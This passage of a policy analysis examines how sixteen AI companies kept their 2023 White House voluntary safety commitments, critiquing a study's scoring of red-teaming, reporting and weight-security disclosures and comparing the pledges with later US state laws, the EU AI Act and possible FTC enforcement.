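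Amazon, Google and OpenAI all described their testing at some length, but none of them reported a model that had failed a safety test or listed every model it had released and who had tested each one. Five good examples of red-teaming could therefore come from a company that tested all five of its models or from one that tested five out of twenty.

Grant Fergusson of EPIC, the privacy group, told Transformer that even where companies claimed to have done comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what the testers had looked for. Miller noticed that none of the updates companies sent to MLex contained the word "audit". The pledges don't require audits, so this wasn't a breach, but it meant that nobody independent had checked the updates.

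The reports also mix new work with old. Palantir listed a bug bounty that dates from 2019, and OpenAI listed a grant programme for public input on AI rules that it announced in May 2023, two months before it signed. Neither company hid the dates, but work that predates the commitments can't show that signing changed anything.

The vaguest pledges were the easiest to report on, and almost any large AI company could have found something to list under them, whether or not it had signed. Under information sharing, which was supposed to cover dangerous abilities and attempts to defeat safeguards, Google included its contributions of tools and resources to a national research programme. Under the pledge on society's greatest challenges, OpenAI included a phone number for talking to ChatGPT and an account of how the job site Indeed uses its products, though it warned that some of its examples went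 beyond the commitments.

The Brennan Center's experience shows how little an outsider can do with such material. It told companies it would assess their progress on both the White House pledges and the 2024 Munich accord on AI and elections, but the ratings in its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) cover only the Munich accord and depend entirely on what companies reported. In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the center says it accepted every claim as true and judged whether the claim was specific and covered the whole commitment.

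Scores therefore depended partly on how fully companies described their work. About two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report, some of which may have done more than companies that answered every question. The later study by Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by searching for public evidence instead of relying on replies, though it couldn't give credit for work that companies hadn't made public.

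## Sixteen companies scored on thirty indicators

In August 2025, two years after the first companies signed, Wang and three colleagues from Brown, Harvard and Stanford released the first study to check all sixteen signatories against all eight pledges. They turned the pledges into thirty yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company met them. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

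These figures measure how much of its conduct each company had documented in public by 31 December 2024, not the share of its promises that it kept. Some of the figures depend heavily on how the researchers worded and counted the indicators.

### How the scoring worked

The White House gave no test for whether a company had done enough, so the researchers split each pledge into parts they could score yes or no. The pledge on societal risks, for example, commits companies "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Each of those became an indicator. Red-teaming had three indicators: whether a company's own staff tested its models, whether outsiders did, and whether the tests covered all five risk areas.

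Pledges with more indicators count more toward a company's total score. The pledge on model reports has seven indicators and the one on bounties has two, so model reports count three and a half times as much. If all eight pledges counted equally, the average score would be 49%.

To score the sixteen companies on thirty indicators, the researchers collected each company's main documents, such as blog posts, technical reports, model reports and product policies. They then ran a standard query through the AI search service Perplexity to find anything they had missed, and checked the pages it returned. They accepted only material that a company had deliberately published about itself, so the Washington Post's story about OpenAI compressing GPT-4o's safety tests into a week couldn't affect OpenAI's score.

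Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI and Llama 3.3 for Meta. Some of their choices are odd. They judged Microsoft on its own small model, Phi-4, although its main products ran on OpenAI's models. For Google they chose Gemini 1.0, which newer versions had already replaced. Two of Google's points for reporting appear to rest on documents about Gemma, a separate family of models.

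Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the other 117. The team calls this substantial agreement, but two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. If both scorers awarded points at roughly the rate in the final results, Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, would be about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Statisticians usually call a value of 0.5 moderate agreement.

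The disputed scores average about seven per company, and each point is worth 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic therefore means very little, but the 21-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is much more meaningful.

The team wrote detailed criteria for each indicator as disagreements came up, and some of the criteria are stricter than the pledge. For example, companies had promised to help citizens understand the nature, capabilities, limitations and impact of AI. The point for this required a lasting educational programme that covered all four, and no company earned it. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but OpenAI got no credit for it because the fund's description mentioned only capabilities.

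Other points were easier to get. Cohere listed the languages its model supports, which was enough to earn the point for reporting the model's limitations. OpenAI's report on o1 describes a number of safety problems, but OpenAI didn't earn that point because the scorers wanted a more comprehensive account.

### The scores

| Company | Signed | Total points (of 30) | Score | Red-teaming points (of 3) | Reporting points (of 7) |
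|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83.3% | 3 | 5 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80.0% | 3 | 7 |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 76.7% | 2 | 6 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73.3% | 1 | 5 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 20 | 66.7% | 1 | 6 |
| Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 66.7% | 2 | 5 |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53.3% | 0 | 6 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 15 | 50.0% | 2 | 6 |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 | 50.0% | 0 | 4 |
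| Palantir | September 2023 | 14 | 46.7% | 0 | 3 |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43.3% | 1 | 5 |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 12 | 40.0% | 1 | 3 |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 11 | 36.7% | 0 | 3 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 36.7% | 0 | 3 |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 36.7% | 1 | 4 |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13.3% | 0 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues give inconsistent scores for Palantir and Scale AI. They report 36.7% for each in their discussion of the results, but their grid of individual scores adds up to 46.7% for Palantir and 40% for Scale AI. The table uses the higher totals because they produce the paper's average of 44.6% for the September signatories. Scale AI's extra point is doubtful, though, because Wang and colleagues award it in the grid for sharing safety information with other companies but deny it in their written explanation on the grounds that Scale AI's partnerships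 are commercial.

The overall average also varies, from 52% in the summary of the longer paper to 54% in the summary printed with the conference version. The results in both papers give 53.3%, which matches the grid.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-made content (92%) and model reports (64%). They scored 55% on societal research, 53% on information sharing, and about 35% each on red-teaming, bounties and society's major problems. They scored lowest on securing model weights. Every company earned the point for describing what its model can do, which companies have reason to advertise anyway. Every company also earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all sixteen belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the institute.

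Apple's score is the least comparable with the others because the company had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the September signatories had more than fifteen months. Apple was planning to label AI-generated images in their metadata, for example, but the researchers found no evidence that it had started.

### Points for things a company doesn't make

The 92% score for content marking is misleading. Eight of the sixteen companies, including Anthropic, IBM and Palantir, had flagship products that generated no images or sound, and the researchers gave each of them all four points by default. Amazon also got its point for audio by default because its Nova models produced none. In all, 33 of the 59 points awarded for content marking were for types of content that the companies' products didn't generate.

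This makes some sense for judging compliance, since a company with no image generator can't break a promise to watermark its images. But it makes the industry look more active than it was. Without the four content-marking indicators, the average score falls from 53.3% to about 47%. Inflection's score falls from 36.7% to 27%, because four of its eleven points came from this rule. The eight companies that did produce images or sound still did well, earning 27 of a possible 32 points. Apple missed all four of its points, and Stability AI missed one, for audio.

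Palantir benefited from a similar rule on model weights. As far as the researchers knew, it developed no frontier models, so they gave it all three security points by default. This is why the study has two averages for weight security across the sixteen companies. The figure in the results is 22.9% (11 of 48 points), which includes Palantir's three points, and the figure in the summary is 17% (8 of 48), which excludes them.

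Wang and colleagues write in both places that eleven companies scored zero on security. That is right only if Palantir is one of them. If Palantir keeps its default points, ten companies scored zero and Palantir got full marks, which contradicts the statement in the results section that no company did.

Unlike Palantir, Scale AI got no default points for security, though the researchers judged it on Donovan, a software product for military and intelligence planning. With those points, it would have scored 50% instead of 40%. A fairer method might be to leave out any test that doesn't apply to a company. Removing the 33 default points for content marking and Palantir's three for security, along with the corresponding tests, gives an average score of 49.5%.

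The scoring on bounties, by contrast, makes companies look worse. The White House text asks a company to set up a bounty, contest or prize, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Each option is a separate indicator, so a company that kept its promise by doing only one of them could get only half marks. Inflection earned one point for its pilot bounty programme but missed the other because it had no older programme to extend.

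If one option is enough, as the wording implies, eight of the sixteen companies (the seven July signatories and Adobe) kept this pledge, which is 50% rather than the study's 34%. This count is generous, since many of the programmes excluded the kinds of misuse that mattered most, but it is closer to what the companies agreed to.

### What the companies showed about red-teaming

Seven of the sixteen companies showed that their own staff had red-teamed their models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Eight showed that outsiders had tested them: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for covering all the listed risks. The July signatories earned 12 of their 21 possible points for red-teaming, the September signatories earned 5 of 24, and Apple earned none.

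Companies lost coverage points mostly over the newer risks on the list. Google had tested for weapons and societal harms but, according to the scorers, not for the effects of tool use. Amazon and Meta lost the point over both tool use and self-replication, and Microsoft over self-replication. The September signatories had promised to cover only the risks relevant to their models, but the scorers ignored this exception. Anthropic's point is not fully explained. The written reason mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, and another entry mentions tests for autonomous replication, but no entry mentions tool use.

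Even the September group's small total rests mostly on weak evidence. Four of its five points went to Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI for external testing, all on the basis of the DEF CON event in August 2023, a month before these companies signed. The researchers scored Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI on flagship models that came out in 2024, so nobody at DEF CON could have tested those models. Scale AI mainly contributed the platform on which people tested the chatbots.

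The DEF CON event does not appear to meet the researchers' standard, which requires a detailed regime involving independent experts in the relevant subjects. They applied that standard much more strictly to IBM, which had hired an outside company to red-team its Granite models, and to Salesforce, which had run two external exercises. Neither company got the point, because both had published too little about how the testing worked. Without the DEF CON points, the September signatories would have 1 point out of 24, for Nvidia's internal testing.

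Amazon's score may be wrong in the other direction. The researchers found "no relevant evidence" that outsiders had red-teamed its models. But in explaining a different score, they write that Amazon reported using both internal and external red-teaming without giving the results. That report may have been too vague to count, as with IBM, but the researchers don't mention it when explaining the external-testing score.

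### Whether early signers did better

The July signatories averaged 69.0% and the September signatories 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July companies scored higher because their ordinary business fit the pledges better. They doubt that the July group's extra time to publish documents explains the gap, and they are surely right, since the September companies signed less than eight weeks later.

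The gap survives most ways of counting, though its size varies.

| Indicators counted | July signatories | September signatories | Inflection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thirty | 69.0% | 44.6% | 36.7% |
| All except content marking | 64.3% | 36.5% | 26.9% |
| Red-teaming only | 57.1% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Model reports only | 75.5% | 60.7% | 42.9% |

But the July signatories were also a different type of company. Six of the seven belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and no September signatory did. Those six scored highest in the study, averaging 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

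Inflection signed in July but didn't belong to the Forum, so it is the only company that can help separate the effect of signing early from the effect of being a leading developer. It scored 36.7%, below the September average and level with the lowest-scoring September signatories, which gives no sign that signing early made companies more careful.

One company is very little evidence, and Inflection was unusual. Microsoft had hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, so Inflection may have had few people left to test models or write about them. We can't tell from these scores whether signing early had any effect of its own. A more natural explanation for the scores is that the pledges describe the work of large frontier model developers, which six of the first seven companies were.

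Membership of the Forum also earned each company two points directly. The researchers counted it as proof that a company shared safety information with other companies and that it belonged to a body whose members share information about risks. Without those two indicators, members average 72.6% and the other companies 42.1%, so the gap shrinks by only about three percentage points. Members do seem to have documented far more of their work than the rest.

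The exception is reporting. IBM and Nvidia, which signed in September, each earned six of the seven points for model reports, as many as Google and Amazon and more than OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. This pledge requires a document that any developer can write, not a dedicated red team or an agreement with the government.

### Whether a zero means a broken promise

The main objection to the study is that a company can keep a promise without publishing any proof. The researchers accept this, and write that a zero means only that their search found too little public evidence. They also acknowledge that companies sometimes have good reasons not to disclose evidence, such as protecting their security or a partner's confidential information. They still think it is appropriate to judge the companies by what they publish, because the pledges were public and prominent and the companies had declared their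 support for transparency. They add that this is fairer to the companies, since each one controls its own score.

That is a good argument for expecting more disclosure, but a score of zero doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Stability AI got no point for internal red-teaming because its model report didn't distinguish red-teaming by staff from red-teaming by outsiders. Yet according to its reply to the Brennan Center, it already had an internal programme by then. Salesforce had reported nineteen internal exercises but got no point because it didn't show which risks they covered.

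Some of the zeros were probably right. Inflection had written about hiring outside experts to red-team its models, but the scorers wanted details and gave it a zero. Inflection later admitted to the Brennan Center that it was still looking into such testing.

The objection is strongest for the security of model weights, where the study's summary describes "systemically poor performance". Google scored zero for insider-threat detection, as did every other company except Anthropic and, by default, Palantir. A company as large as Google probably has some way of detecting disloyal staff. Meta had said it intended to set up such a programme but gave no evidence that it had. The pledge did not require either company to publish its arrangements, and a detailed description could help a thief.

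Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose a little more without harm. Anthropic, for example, had disclosed that its security standard includes an insider-risk programme without explaining how to evade it. The argument is reasonable, but it supports a finding of poor disclosure rather than poor security.

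For the pledge on model reports, though, a missing document can itself be a breach, because the promise was to publish. All sixteen companies described their models' abilities and fifteen listed uses to avoid, but only seven discussed societal risks such as bias. Only five published the kind of safety evaluations the scorers wanted, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. The pledge names all of these items.

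The researchers write that only the pledge on public reporting committed companies to publish information, but the first pledge, on red-teaming, did too. In both White House texts, companies promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in their model reports. A company that tested a covered model thoroughly but published nothing about its methods would have kept only part of that pledge. Publishing nothing is therefore at least partly a failure on ten of the thirty indicators, those on red-teaming and reporting. Companies earned 56% of the points on those ten, slightly more than on the pledges as a whole.

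A low score proves a breach only if the pledges covered the model being scored. The researchers used each company's flagship model as a common standard, partly because of the September scope clause. Microsoft lost two of its seven reporting points over Phi-4, but it may have owed no report on that model under the July clause because Phi-4 was well behind the best models in the industry.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of companies' published policies on severe risks, warns that taking these documents at face value may underrate a company that has good practices but publishes little, and overrate one that promises a lot and doesn't follow through. Its example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model report despite having committed to sharing evaluation results.

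Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's bounty programme. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for bounties, saying it had extended its scheme to cover problems with its models, but Stein-Perlman's 2024 review had found that the scheme excluded them. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for good steps even when the companies did something else that undermined those steps. Meta got its point for protecting children because it had partnerships with child-safety groups, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

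### The missing comparison

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the pledges had changed a company's behaviour, because the researchers scored each company only once, at the end of 2024, and had no matching score from before July 2023. Some of the evidence they accepted is older than the pledges. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a 2019 source, and both of Meta's points for helping with society's major problems rest on 2022 sources. The DEF CON points have the same problem, because the September companies took part before they signed.

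A comparison with companies that never signed would have helped show whether signing made a difference. Mistral and xAI had both released several models by the end of 2024, and the researchers could have scored them on the same thirty indicators. If Mistral had scored about as well as Cohere, we would have reason to doubt that signing had much effect on developers of that kind. A large gap in Cohere's favor would have suggested that it did, although it could also have meant that more careful companies were more likely to sign.

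Wang and colleagues don't claim that the pledges caused what they found. The progress reports they recommend would have helped show whether the pledges had an effect. A report published in early 2024 could have listed the tests a company ran before it signed and the ones it added afterwards, which are much harder to reconstruct from blog posts years later.

### Three recommendations

The researchers ask governments to make future commitments precise, aim them at the right companies, and let the public check whether companies have kept them.

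The difficulty of scoring the companies is a good argument for precise goals and standards of evidence. Two people using the same criteria disagreed about almost a quarter of the scores, and the researchers blame much of that on the wording of the pledges. The researchers also disagreed with companies about what counted. Meta claimed to have kept the information-sharing pledge by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't public. The pledge's wording doesn't clearly settle which interpretation is right.

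The companies also couldn't have known in 2023 how anyone would score them. Anthropic offered courses on using its Claude models but got no point for education, because the courses weren't aimed at students, workers or the wider public. The pledge mentions students and workers but doesn't specify how closely a course has to be aimed at them. If the White House had specified this, Anthropic could have designed its courses differently or declined to make the promise. But precise rules, such as ones about particular tests, can become outdated quickly. The researchers suggest putting the details in an appendix or supporting document, which would presumably be easier to revise.

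Their second recommendation is that governments write separate commitments for each company or for each role in the supply chain, such as developing a model or building a product on top of one. This would fix the problem with Palantir, whose score on weight security would be uninformative whether it received full marks or none. As an example, the researchers cite the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which give Meta and Microsoft different duties because the two companies run different kinds of platform.

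Companies that publish their models' weights might also need their own terms. Mistral made a related complaint about a later assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the institute's approach penalises open-source work. Mistral argues that businesses using a model with published weights can build in the safety controls they need. Those businesses may not do so, but a test designed for a company that runs its models on its own servers won't cover any controls they do add.

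The third recommendation is the most important, because without it nobody can tell whether better wording has worked. Wang and colleagues propose progress reports after six months. They also praise a web page on which Anthropic lists all its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each, and note that every large developer could produce one. They acknowledge that such a page doesn't show that the actions were sufficient.

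Such a report would still be the company's own account. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of current AI governance, describes self-reporting without outside verification as the only mechanism that holds companies to such commitments. Regular reporting would make companies' accounts easier to compare and harder to withhold, but readers would still have to trust them.

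Asking companies directly can fill some of the gaps. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a survey, and more than half of them answered the latest one, according to Axios. Max Tegmark, the institute's head, said it was "already having an impact in internal discussions". A survey might have earned Stability AI the point for internal red-teaming, but the researchers would have had to take the company's word for it.

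For weight security, the better solution is probably an outside auditor of the kind *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes. An auditor could inspect a company's access records and insider-threat programme in confidence and publish only whether they met the standard. This would show the public whether the company had kept its promise while revealing almost nothing to a thief.

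## Whether the pledges still bound anyone, from the 2023 executive order to the laws of 2026

When the companies signed in 2023, no American law required them to do what they had promised. The federal government gained some legal power over the largest developers that October and gave it up less than fifteen months later. Three state laws and the European Union's AI Act now cover some of the same promises. But none of the state laws requires a company to let outsiders test its models, so that part of the first pledge is still voluntary in the United States.

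### What the executive order added

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of the largest AI models. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

As printed in the Federal Register (2023), the order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (individual calculations), or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The smallest cluster covered could perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days at its theoretical top speed. These thresholds applied until the Commerce Department set its own.

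Developers had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to hand over their red-team test results and describe what they had done about any problems.

The order's reporting requirement went well beyond the pledges. It applied to every company above the threshold, including those that had never signed the pledges. It also applied during training, whereas the red-teaming pledge covered only public releases, so a company could no longer keep a powerful model for its own staff without telling anyone. The pledges let companies leave dangerous findings out of their public reports, but the order made companies report them to the Commerce Department.

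The order did less to strengthen the testing itself. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until those existed, a developer had to report any tests it "has conducted" relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. A company that had never tested for self-replication would have had nothing to report on it. The list resembles the one in the pledges but omits bias and chemical and radiological weapons. The reporting rules also let companies decide whether to use outside experts.

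### The revocation

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome, CIO Dive reported. Three days later he signed another order directing agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, as described in McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

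None of this withdrew the pledges. The companies had made them, so Trump could not revoke them as he could an executive order, and the expiry clause doesn't mention a change of president. Several companies said after the election that their commitments had not changed. But Biden's officials, the pledges' main audience, had at least wanted the companies to keep them, while the new administration was trying to reduce the demands on AI developers.

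Trump partly changed course in June 2026, after the debut of Anthropic's Mythos model made the White House reconsider the government's role in testing. His new order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expanded national security reviews of the most advanced models but kept them voluntary. According to CIO Dive, an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days for a review, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought too long. Because the reviews are voluntary, they probably don't count as the kind of regulation that would end the pledges.

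### When the pledges expire

The companies intended their pledges to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In 2023 this condition probably seemed unimportant, since most people expected Congress to take years to act. The condition became important in January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect.

The clause doesn't specify whose regulations count. The July document's introduction mentions the administration's plans for executive action and bipartisan legislation, which suggests that the clause refers to federal rules. If only federal rules count, nothing has replaced the pledges and all eight are still in effect. But a company, especially one based in San Francisco, could reasonably argue that a California statute is a regulation too.

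It's also unclear whether the eight pledges expire together or one at a time. It makes more sense to judge each pledge separately, by whether a law on the same subject applies to the company that made it. If the pledges expired together, either a law on model weights could end the promise to watermark images, or no pledge could end until some government had regulated AI companies' support for cancer research. A rule for OpenAI also shouldn't free Cohere from its promise if Cohere is too small for the rule to cover.

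The text doesn't provide for a law that is later withdrawn, either. If the reporting duty in Biden's order had been enough to replace part of the pledges, Trump's revocation of the order would have left a gap unless the old promise somehow revived. The companies don't seem to have read the text that way. OpenAI and Anthropic both still listed the pledges on their websites in 2025.

### What the state laws require

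SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, and counts any later fine-tuning towards the total. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A computing threshold is much easier to apply than the scope clauses in the 2023 commitments, but it can go out of date, so the law requires a state agency to recommend changes to the definitions every year.

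*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from both outsiders and staff, which is nearly the same subject as the third pledge. The developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. This closes one gap in the reporting pledge, which had no deadline.

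The law is weaker on outside testing. The framework has to describe the company's approach to "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks, and each report has to state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by truthfully stating that nobody from outside had tested the model. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)" among the required disclosures.

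SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it writes, so a company that promises outside testing there has to carry it out. The law can therefore turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But because the company chooses what goes into the framework, it also has a reason to promise less than it would have in a blog post.

The law also covers fewer dangers than the pledge. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition includes help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so it seems to exclude a model that helps a human hacker find a software flaw. It does not include bias or discrimination.

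SB 53 dropped an earlier California bill's requirement for annual audits by independent assessors, as well as requirements to disclose testing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company big enough to be a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it uses largely the same definitions and structure as California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Its most important addition, an annual audit of large developers by an independent third party, starts only in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that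 neither California nor New York has a similar requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before its final passage gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and bars the developer from tying payment to the result. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe. A developer whose framework doesn't include outside red-teaming could pass the audit without doing any.

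### What the European rules add

The EU AI Act goes further on testing. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming). The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers also have to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

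The EU AI Act's red-teaming requirement is the closest legal match for the first pledge. A company that sells a covered model in Europe must red-team it, but the Act's documentation rules allow the testing to be internal, external or both. The public may learn less from the European rules than from California's. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the EU's disclosures go directly to regulators, while California requires companies to post their reports on a public website.

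The table compares each pledge with these laws. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

| Pledge | State laws | EU AI Act | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Large developers assess catastrophic risks and disclose any role for outsiders | Developers of the most capable models must run adversarial tests | Testing by outside experts |
| Information sharing | Developers report serious incidents to the state | Developers report serious incidents to regulators | Sharing with other companies |
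| Model weights | Large developers publish and follow security practices | Developers of the most capable models must secure them | Little, for companies the laws cover |
| Bounties | No equivalent | No equivalent | All of it |
| Marking AI-made content | Not in these laws | A separate article requires marking | Marking outside Europe, unless another law applies |
| Model reports | Developers publish a report by the release date | Mostly documents for regulators and business customers | Public discussion of bias and of most limitations |
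| Research on societal risks | No equivalent | No equivalent | All of it |
| Help with society's problems | No equivalent | No equivalent | All of it |

On a generous reading of the expiry clause, the largest developers could claim that law has replaced their pledge on model weights and much of their pledge on reports, but they can't plausibly say the same of outside red-teaming or bounties. Smaller signatories, and companies such as Palantir that build on other developers' models, may never come under these laws, so their 2023 pledges are still in effect.

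Anthropic's website suggests that the company keeps its legal obligations separate from its voluntary promises. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other rules. Anthropic (2026) still describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy as its "voluntary safety policy", which may go beyond what regulators require. That policy is not one of the White House pledges, but it shows that a company can accept a new law without dropping its earlier promises.

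### Disputes over adherence

One of the clearest disputes began in March 2025, when the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 pledges from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The timing looked suspicious because Trump had revoked Biden's order only weeks before. Another set of Biden-era commitments, on image-based sexual abuse, remained on the site.

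Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the removal "isn't a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he said. Surviving copies of the page support him. Anthropic (2024) listed the pledges fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments, and Anthropic (2025) listed them in the same position again by the end of August.

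The page was not a very good record of adherence even before the removal. In the 2024 version, Anthropic labelled its practices with the related commitments, such as the G7 code of conduct or the Seoul promises. None of the labels named the 2023 White House pledges, which appeared only in the list at the end. A reader checking how Anthropic kept its red-teaming pledge would have had to work out which paragraphs were relevant.

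The disputes about model reports concerned what companies actually did. Google published a short report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. By saying earlier that a report was on the way, Google had accepted that it owed one, so only the timing was in dispute. OpenAI denied that it owed a report on GPT-4.1 at all, saying that it was not a frontier model.

Both answers would be harder to defend under SB 53. A late report would break the law if the model was above the computing threshold, and whether GPT-4.1 needed one would depend on how much computing power went into it, not on whether OpenAI had a better model. However, the law exempts models that a developer shares mainly so that others can evaluate them, and Google had called its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. A company might use that label to justify delaying a report, although the argument would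 be weak for a product open to ordinary users.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping a 2023 promise to stop training and withhold a model if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards, according to Futurism. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, described the change as part of a trend in which leading developers weaken their safety promises as the profits at stake grow.

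This didn't break the White House pledges, which never required a company to stop anything. Kaplan's reason is still relevant to them, because xAI and the leading Chinese companies never signed. If Anthropic thinks a promise now puts it at too great a disadvantage because rivals haven't made it, it could apply the same reasoning to months of outside testing.

Two public indexes from 2025 give a broader comparison, though they cover only some of the signatories. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that only three of the seven companies it assessed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. Meta was the only other White House signatory in the group. The finding covers testing in general, so it doesn't show that outsiders did the testing.

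The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project led from Stanford, scores companies on what they disclose about their models. In December 2025 the average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had changed the questions. IBM came first with 95. Wang and colleagues had given IBM no points for red-teaming a year earlier, so either IBM had started to publish much more or the two teams were looking for different things.

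### Whether a broken pledge could count as deception

One way to enforce the pledges indirectly is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. It has no rule on how much a company must red-team a model, but it could act against a company that misled customers about how much red-teaming it had done.

Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC has to show that a claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

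If a company released a powerful new model that no outsider had tested, the FTC could cite the company's 2023 signature. The company might reply that it had intended to keep the promise when it signed, or that the scope clause didn't cover the model. A later statement about what the company is doing would be much better evidence. Examples include Clark's claim that Anthropic continues to follow the pledges and OpenAI's statement that it tested GPT-4o externally to meet its White House commitments. There is no evidence that either was false, but an investigator could check such claims against a company's records.

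Many of the pledges are too vague for the FTC to enforce. It would be very hard to prove that a company had not given "significant attention" to a risk or had failed to support its trust and safety team "generally". The promises to publish a report on each significant new model and to limit access to weights are more specific. But few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer stores the weights, so the FTC might struggle to show that a false claim about weight storage affected customers. A claim that independent experts had checked a product for dangerous behaviour is more likely to matter to a parent or a hospital.

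Companies can also protect themselves through careful wording. Anthropic's page on its commitments lists internal and external red-teaming among the testing techniques that "we may employ". That statement would still be true if the company skipped one of them for a particular model.

SB 53 more directly bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their frontier models, or about how they manage those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A false claim that outside biologists had tested a model for weapons risks could break this rule even if no customer had relied on it. The rule probably wouldn't cover a false claim about tests for bias, because bias is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

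### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

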